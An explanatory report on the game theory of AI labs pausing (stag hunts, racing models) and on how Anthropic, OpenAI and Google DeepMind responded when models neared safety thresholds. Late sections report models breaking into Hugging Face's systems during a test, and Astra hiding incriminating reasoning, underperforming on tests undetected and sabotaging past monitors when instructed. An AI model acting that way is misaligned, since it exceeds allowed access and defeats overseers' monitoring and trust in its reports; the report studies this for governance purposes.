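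If continuing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the danger outweighs the extra profit, a lab does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Pausing is worth 3 if the rival also pauses and 0 if it doesn't, while continuing is worth 2 if the rival pauses and 1 if it doesn't. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so pausing is the better choice when p is above 50%.

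Published thresholds could help a lot in a stag hunt, where each lab will pause if it thinks the other probably will too, and race otherwise. If two labs each put the other's chance of pausing at 40%, both will race, but if credible frameworks raise that estimate to 60%, both will pause without any change in payoffs or threat of a fine.

The more rivals a lab has, the more confident it must be in each one for pausing to make sense. Suppose a pause works only if every lab joins it, and each rival pauses with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them pause is 0.8³, or 0.512, which is just enough to make pausing worthwhile. With four, the chance falls to 0.41, and the lab does better by continuing, even though it trusts each rival as much as before. With ten, it would need to be about 93% sure that each one would pause.

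*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate: they trust one another to cooperate, gain a lot when everyone does, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by exploiting others' restraint, and expect to do badly if nobody cooperates. These correspond to the five numbers in the example. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff of a joint pause from 3 to 4 lowers the trust a lab needs from 50% to 33%. Raising the payoff of a lone pause from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect.

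### Rivals that would rather race

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of these policies and later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of today's industry because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see another developer's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He does not regard the race as a coordination problem either.

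Taken literally, that remark fits the prisoner's dilemma quite well. A rival's pause is an opportunity in that game because it raises the value of continuing from 1 to 4. The dilemma fails to fit only if a company prefers the race to a joint pause. A company slightly behind the leader might have that preference if it thought the danger was small and expected a joint pause to keep it in second place. Its payoffs might be 4 for continuing alone, 2 if both continue, 1 if both pause and 0 for pausing alone.

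A lab facing a company that prefers racing to a joint pause does better by continuing, as it would in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, both labs would sign an enforceable agreement to pause, because it would raise each lab's payoff from 1 to 3. The company that prefers the race would refuse, because the agreement would lower its payoff from 2 to 1, so somebody would have to compensate it or force it to pause.

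Public statements by leading executives point the other way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026). If these executives meant what they said, their companies are in something like a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But such statements are easy to make, and these came from people near the front. Karnofsky's claim concerns companies further back, and outsiders can't check it because he chooses not to name them. It is plausible for at least some of them, and a single company's refusal is enough to block a pause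 that needs everyone.

*Racing to Ruin* shows that merely suspecting a rival will never stop can lead firms into disaster. In its model, two firms develop a technology that could destroy the profits of both. Each would stop if it knew the other would, but its rival may be a type that never stops, and it learns that a rival has stopped only after a delay. If the firms think it too unlikely that their rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If they think it somewhat more likely, they may either stop at once or race forever. If they think it more likely still, two firms that are both willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

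How much a firm needs to trust its rival depends heavily on the danger. In one of the paper's illustrations, the boundaries between these cases are about a 9% and a 17% chance that the rival is willing to stop. They are so low because the illustration assumes extreme danger. Racing firms would meet disaster after one unit of time on average, while the discount rate is only 10% per unit. If the hazard were 0.6 per unit instead of 1, a firm would stop first only if it saw at least about a 38% chance that its rival was willing to stop. Rivals that would exploit a pause therefore do the most damage when the danger is moderate, or when companies believe it is.

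In this model, faster detection makes stopping first safer, because a rival that is willing to stop will do so sooner. But it also means a lab loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, this can prevent a joint stop that would otherwise have worked.

### Racing to the Precipice

A lab under pressure may gradually take less care without ever facing a clear choice between pausing and continuing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI.

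Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so when μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

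In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The calculation is short when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Say that all n teams choose the same safety level s, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

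The two balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose total safety if this comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1) instead, again up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

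| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking a risk. Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. Extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

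Information about capability makes the race less safe because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety level. The race is always at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they know only their own or everyone's. Knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own if capability matters little and enmity is low.

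This result would be awkward for safety frameworks, which ask developers to test their models and publish what they find. In the model, the leader also takes less care as its lead shrinks. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and if the runner-up closes half the gap, the level falls to 0.2. Anthropic similarly promises to delay only while it has a significant lead.

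### What changes when labs can watch and respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once. Real labs watch each other for years, and a lab that speeds up may provoke its rivals to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety, which could mean alignment research or society's preparedness, improves independently at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and that risk never falls as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

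The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it would be to race forever. Take a case in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed:

- **Below 0.5**, the firms race, and they cannot sustain a joint safe pace.
- **Between 0.5 and 1**, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
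- **Above 1**, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both keep pace with safety. Racing adds half a unit of speed, and joint progress raises profits at a rate of 2 − 1, so the gain is 0.5. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If the firm slows, it gives up 2 × 0.5, or 1, from its own growth. In this example, the danger must therefore be twice as great to justify slowing alone as to justify slowing together.

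In the middle range, a leader that slows alone can lose out even though both firms would be better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh set the effective hazard at 0.9 and compare a leader that races at once with one that keeps to a safe pace until its rival catches up, and then races. Against a rival that never slows, the cautious leader earns about 1.5% less than the one that races at once. That difference is small, but a purely selfish firm would still race. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from slowing briefly even if its rival never slows. A threshold could then hold without any promise, because crossing it would leave the leader worse off.

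When the danger is in the middle range, pacing relies on a threat. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and races forever after any departure. This threat can overcome the temptation to defect that prevents cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but only if the rival notices the departure in time. If the safe pace is half the maximum speed, a firm that hides its progress for six months can build a lead worth three months of top-speed work before anyone reacts. When the danger is in the middle range and cannot rise too high, pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough.

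Openness helps here because firms can punish rivals for what they see, which they could not do in *Racing to the Precipice*, where openness did harm. For thresholds, this suggests that publishing capability results is safest when rivals can respond to them. A lab that learns a competitor is close behind, but has no way to influence it, may just hurry.

### One lab's restraint against a common rule

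Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies what a lone lab can achieve. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses top human scientists. It is based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan presents the results as illustrations, not forecasts.

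| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab holds back, two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 81% |

The lone lab achieves about 27% of what the common rule achieves, which is still a large reduction. Most of it comes from the lab's own restraint. In the model, each lab accounts for a third of the danger, so the total would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't slow down at all. Whether they do depends on how large the prize is for leading the industry. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, a modest slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up.

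A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold in this model, because each of the three labs would gain by speeding up from the slow pace that suits them all together. Under the common rule, the labs accept a month's delay if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the same delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.083, which is 33 times as much, because the lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds and loses ground in the contest by waiting.

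Better safety research lowers risk less than it should, for a similar reason. If labs learned 25% more from each month of safety work and kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. A safeguard required by a threshold could lose some of its benefit in the same way if it made a lab feel safe enough to speed up.

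### Assumptions that decide the answers

The most important assumption in Gan's model is that labs can use extra time to make their models safer. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen the period in which dangerous models were in use, and even a common rule would not slow the race. A pause in training therefore does little good unless the lab has a plan for using the time.

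The models also differ on which labs cause the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most advanced firm's capability counts, so a pause by the second-place firm doesn't reduce the risk. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the danger and can reduce it. Which assumption fits better probably depends on the threat. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could come from any lab. With bioweapons, attackers can pick whichever capable system has the weakest safeguards, so one lab's restraint may remove very little danger.

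Most of these models also treat the danger as known. But one lab may think a catastrophe likely while another thinks it nearly impossible, so they expect different payoffs from the same choices. A rival that prefers to race may simply not believe in the danger. Gan's results depend heavily on the starting risk. If it is 25%, a common rule lowers it by only 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as a cost of disaster, and firms that also cared about harm to other people would find it easier to slow down.

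Finally, labs are not identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two symmetric players and a fixed rate of learning about safety, and lists both as limitations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead two states towards a moratorium, therefore accounts for the gap between them. A leading lab may be able to pause because it is ahead, while a lagging one may cut corners to catch up. This supports part of Karnofsky's argument, because a leader has to worry about the companies most likely to exploit a pause.

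### Whether a careful lab lowers risk by staying in the race

Anthropic argues that if a responsible developer stopped alone, it would leave the race to less careful ones. Suppose four labs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94%. If the careful lab leaves, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. For staying to be as safe as leaving, the careful lab would have to bring every lab's risk down from 1% to about 0.75%.

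The requirement depends on whether the careful lab is safer than the others. If its own risk is 0.2%, it only has to lower each rival's risk by about 7%. If it is no safer than the others and can influence only its rivals, it has to lower theirs by a third. It could do this by publishing safety methods that rivals adopt, or through the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes, but it would have to show that these effects were large enough. If rivals respond to better safety methods by racing faster, as in Gan's model, the methods would have to cut risk by more to compensate. If racing cancelled the same 26% to 34% of the initial cut in this example, a net cut of a quarter would require an initial cut of 34% to 38%.

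The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the careful lab's presence may push the others to hurry. If each rival's risk fell to 0.8% after the careful lab left, the total risk would be 2.38%, and staying would have to cut every lab's risk by 40% to match that. The effect could be large. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75% to 53% when two labs race instead of three, entirely because the two race more slowly.

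Leaving could also make the other labs more dangerous. Rivals might hire the departing lab's researchers, take over its customers or attract a new competitor into the field. If this raised each remaining lab's risk by a third, to 1.33%, the total would be back at about 3.94%, and leaving would not have reduced it. Karnofsky expects something similar, since he thinks a lone pause today would galvanize other developers and help them recruit and raise money. If the labs share the same methods, their risks are not independent, and a flaw common to all of them would remain after one left.

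A pause is also less drastic than leaving, because a lab that stops training for six months can keep its safety researchers at work and continue selling its existing models. So even if the argument against leaving is right, it doesn't follow that a lab should ignore its thresholds. Karnofsky makes a better argument for keeping up with rivals. He argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, though this only works if the leader eventually proposes one.

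### Why a promise to pause is hard to believe

A lab that adopts a pause commitment gets some benefits immediately, such as the trust of recruits and regulators. The disadvantages come later, if a model reaches the threshold. By then the lab has already had those benefits, and it weighs what it would lose by pausing against what it would lose by breaking its word.

For instance, a lab might expect to lose $3 billion in goodwill if it broke its promise. If a pause costs it $200 million a month when it makes the promise, it can hold out for 15 months before breaking the promise becomes cheaper. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the business has grown and a pause costs $1 billion a month. The same promise now holds for only three months. (A lab that believes its model is dangerous would wait longer, but then the belief is doing the work.)

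Rivals can make the same calculation, and if they expect the lab to resume after three months, its promise won't persuade them to risk a pause of their own. It therefore won't create the trust that cooperation in a stag hunt depends on. Gradual growth in the value of AI makes the problem worse, because the thresholds that call for the longest pauses come last, when the lab would lose the most by stopping.

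A promise can also fail without anyone openly breaking it. Karnofsky writes that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. His account comes from someone who wanted to drop the promise, but the incentive he describes follows directly from the policy's design, because harsher consequences for crossing a threshold give a company more to gain from a test result that falls below it.

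Smaller commitments are easier to believe. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to misuse for weapons. The policy worked, in his account, because the goal was ambitious but achievable and the company would have found it embarrassing to miss. Embarrassment may be enough to make a company finish a filter, but it is unlikely to make one give up a year of progress. Karnofsky doesn't expect such a policy to make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own.

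Threats to resume are more credible than promises to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, each of which gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the country still pausing gets 0.6. Once that country discovers the breach, it prefers 1.0 to 0.6, so its rival can believe that it will restart. A 32% chance of discovering the breach in time is then enough to remove the incentive to cheat, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Conditional commitments have this advantage over unilateral ones because a lab can punish a breach by resuming, which it would want to do anyway.

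### How long a lead lasts

A lab with a lead can pause for some time without losing its place, and the pause can be longer than the lead itself. A follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as the gap closes, so it slows down. If the follower's own research speed is constant, it takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u times the length of the original lead to catch up, where u is the ratio of its progress from learning to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

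| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | How long a six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Half | 8.3 months |
| Four fifths | 12.1 months |

Gan's main case is close to the last row. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. On these estimates, the leader could pause alone for at most 12 months before the rival overtook it.

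Rivals' computing power keeps growing during a pause, which shortens the time a leader has to respond. If both countries pause for a year and the follower then secretly resumes, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up. After a two-year pause, it needs 5.7 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, because it repeats the leader's work with more computing power than the leader had at the time.

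Leading labs in the same country are probably more evenly matched than the leader and follower in Gan's main case. Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months. If they have similar computing power and learn quickly from each other, a three-month lead might allow a pause of only two or three months. Slowing down instead of stopping would help little between equals. In Gan's main case, the leader can keep its lead while spending less than 1% of its computing power on capability research, but only because the follower's research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability.

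A pause that short is long enough only if safety research is sufficiently productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity the scenario assumes, that would take at least 17.2 months with all of the lab's computing power. If development takes 18 months at full speed and the lab's lead allows 12 months of delay, the lab has 30 months. It can then meet the limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), and in practice more, because developing the model also takes computing power. With only three months of delay, the minimum rises to 82%. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so a lab that starts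 a three-month pause can't know whether it will be enough.

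## What developers did when their models reached a threshold

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported models that had reached a threshold, might have reached one, or were getting close. Usually the developer added safeguards and carried on. Among the cases here, only OpenAI's Astra had its training interrupted because of a threshold, and a separate security incident explains part of that interruption.

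| Date | Model | What the developer concluded | Response | Cost or delay | Strength of binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | It might help novices make bioweapons | Misuse filters and tighter security | Staff time; wrongly blocked requests | Safeguards added |
| By June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | It was near the critical level for cyberattacks | Faster work on safeguards | No delay announced | Weak at most |
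| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | It might be High in biology | Misuse safeguards at release | No delay announced | Safeguards added |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | It was near the critical level for weapons | Extra safeguards | No delay announced | Safeguards added |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | It should count as High in cybersecurity | Misuse safeguards; a trusted-access program | Friction for some users | Safeguards added |
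| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | It was below the level for automated research, but this was hard to show | A report on sabotage risk | Staff time | Weak at most |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | It was Critical in cybersecurity | A pause for work below a new security standard; limited access at release | Several weeks; extra computing for monitoring | Release restricted, some training stopped |

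Several longer delays are missing from this table because no threshold caused them.

### Anthropic's bioweapons safeguards

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one before. It first activated Level 3, or ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and presented the activation as a precaution. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, testers had found that the model might be able to help novices make bioweapons. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modeling suggested that a user might be able to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

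ASL-3 had one standard for protecting the model's weights and another for preventing misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic had sketched its plan for preventing misuse. The company would vary access depending on the customer. Classifiers (models trained to recognize dangerous content) would check requests and answers in real time and could stop an answer partway. A slower system would scan conversations afterwards, using a model that was cheap to run to pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. A response team would look for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and retrain the classifiers against them.

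The best evidence that the threshold caused this work is Karnofsky's statement, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them. Much of the difficulty was getting busy people across the company to cooperate. They had to build the classifiers into the products, keep running costs low, deal with customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling the models on other platforms ran the classifiers too. The policy made this a declared company goal, which the Responsible Scaling Officer could track across departments.

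Publishing the reasoning seems to have helped as well. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Karnofsky is an interested party, though, since he led the rewrite that removed Anthropic's pause commitment. His account supports his argument that a policy can achieve a lot without a credible threat to stop. Anthropic also had other reasons to build good filters, including its reputation. But some of his account is unflattering, including his admission that he is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on these few topics was worth the effort.

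Karnofsky is less positive about security. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought that even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that concentrating on a few such measures drew effort away from ordinary security. Anthropic settled part of the disagreement eight days before the release by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard. The threshold therefore probably changed what Anthropic did about misuse, but on security the company partly adjusted the requirement to what it could achieve.

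### First alerts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did this as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

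OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgment such a rating still took a year later. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On a set of virology problems, it scored 56%, above the indicative threshold of 31%, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On a test about errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. On a third test, it scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but many of its answers were refusals. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses may well know the answer, and this raised the score to 90%. Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI rated it High. OpenAI also noted that two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion.

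The Critical level in biology is harder to test. OpenAI used four proxies for the ability to design new pathogens, and Astra reached the indicative threshold on none of them. In one, the model had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble properly. It scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set that threshold provisionally, with advice from internal and external experts. If the experts had suggested 0.5, Astra would have reached it, and OpenAI would have had to consider halting development more seriously. The other three results were further from their thresholds, so the overall conclusion depends less on any single number.

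OpenAI announced its first High rating in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It also offered $10 million in credits for using its models and began a trusted-access pilot, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse with every launch since then. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, its later model Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, while Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

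Google DeepMind sets early-warning alerts below its critical capability levels to catch a model whose successors might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer before answering, crossed the alert threshold for help with weapons. Google DeepMind added safeguards although it did not have enough evidence to say the model had reached the critical level.

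An alert like this gives a company time to prepare and requires it to give up little, so it can work even in a close race. But because the company gives up little, the alert is weak evidence that thresholds constrain developers. Google DeepMind might have done the same work on about the same schedule without it.

### Disputed and missed obligations

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, critics accused it of breaking a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without doing so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was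 approaching ASL-4, and that these were still missing.

Anthropic seems to be right that it complied with the policy in force in May 2025. But anyone who relied on the 2023 promise would have expected the warning tests to exist by then. The company had withdrawn that part of the promise before it came due. Its main page of policy changes did not mention the withdrawal, although a marked-up document linked from the page did.

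Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. In a review of the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all three lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but the other two could have led the company to underestimate a model's abilities, which the buffer was meant to prevent. More worryingly, the August 2026 risk report described a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

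OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity led to a dispute about what its framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it required against misaligned behavior by the model. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models rated High that could also work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

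Other complaints concern models that developers released without the expected safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later, explaining that the initial release was experimental. This model crossed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and people were using it before they could read about that result. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards), on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That distinction may be reasonable, but the developer draws it. If a company can decide that its own release is experimental or not at the frontier, outsiders may not learn whether the model was near a threshold until the information is no longer useful.

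### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not release the model to the public. Only a closed group of partners could use it. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* attributes the decision to concerns about cybersecurity and governance. Anthropic said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

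The restriction was almost certainly a separate judgment, not a requirement of the framework. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and it promised a delay because of the company's lead only for models far enough along in automating research. The framework may have influenced the decision indirectly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, assessed what the model might do of its own accord, including how well it could keep secrets and reason without leaving a readable trace. But Anthropic said it kept the model from the public because the model was skilled at hacking.

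This was also the longest delay to a release among the cases here. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic delayed the release for about four months while rivals were catching up, even though it had no relevant threshold. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and made the claim months later, and the size of the lead is his estimate. His account is consistent with the models of races, in which a leader can give up part of its lead without losing first place.

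Anthropic ended the restriction once it thought its safeguards were good enough. On May 28 it said it had made "swift progress" on them and would offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9.

Three days later, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. According to a notice that Anthropic gives its models, reproduced in Willison (2026), the company suspended access on June 12 to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce and restored it on July 1, the day after the department lifted the controls. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models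 could find without a jailbreak. The 19-day suspension was unrelated to any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

### Astra and the first Critical rating

During an internal OpenAI test in the summer of 2026, several of the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored this work gradually as it made each part safer. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

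Astra had not taken part in the break-in. But on August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The next day, OpenAI announced stricter security for its more capable models and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public example of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities.

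It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI names both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons, and it dates the two-week pause in training to the break-in. But according to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically.

Some effects are easier to trace to the threshold. Before August 7, OpenAI required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and for tests that involved tools. Once it thought Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security to all work on Astra, citing the same possibility. On August 18, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. This is the clearest evidence that a threshold can stop some training at a leading developer while its rivals continue.

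OpenAI announced new controls within a day of its finding and continued only the work that could meet them. Its framework requires a halt at the Critical threshold, but the halt can be this short when the company is ready to specify its safeguards. A less prepared developer would have faced a longer halt, so the rule rewards preparation, as it was partly meant to.

The largest reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. The tests had become hard to pass off as ambiguous:

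- Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better than its predecessor, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- Working with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer underneath. In a well-protected operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

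OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The company judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and had some good evidence for this. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

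However, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways OpenAI monitors the model. When testers instructed it to, Astra could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. Six days after the release, OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere. The decision was OpenAI's to make, and a stricter judge might have waited for more evidence.

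OpenAI says the delay brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by whatever it monitors. Meanwhile, some rivals kept going. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the slowdown with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI did not invoke its rival clause in its announcements about Astra, although Anthropic had been selling models with strong cyber capabilities since the summer. The threshold therefore held for a few weeks at moderate cost, but the Astra case gives little evidence of whether it would have held for six months.

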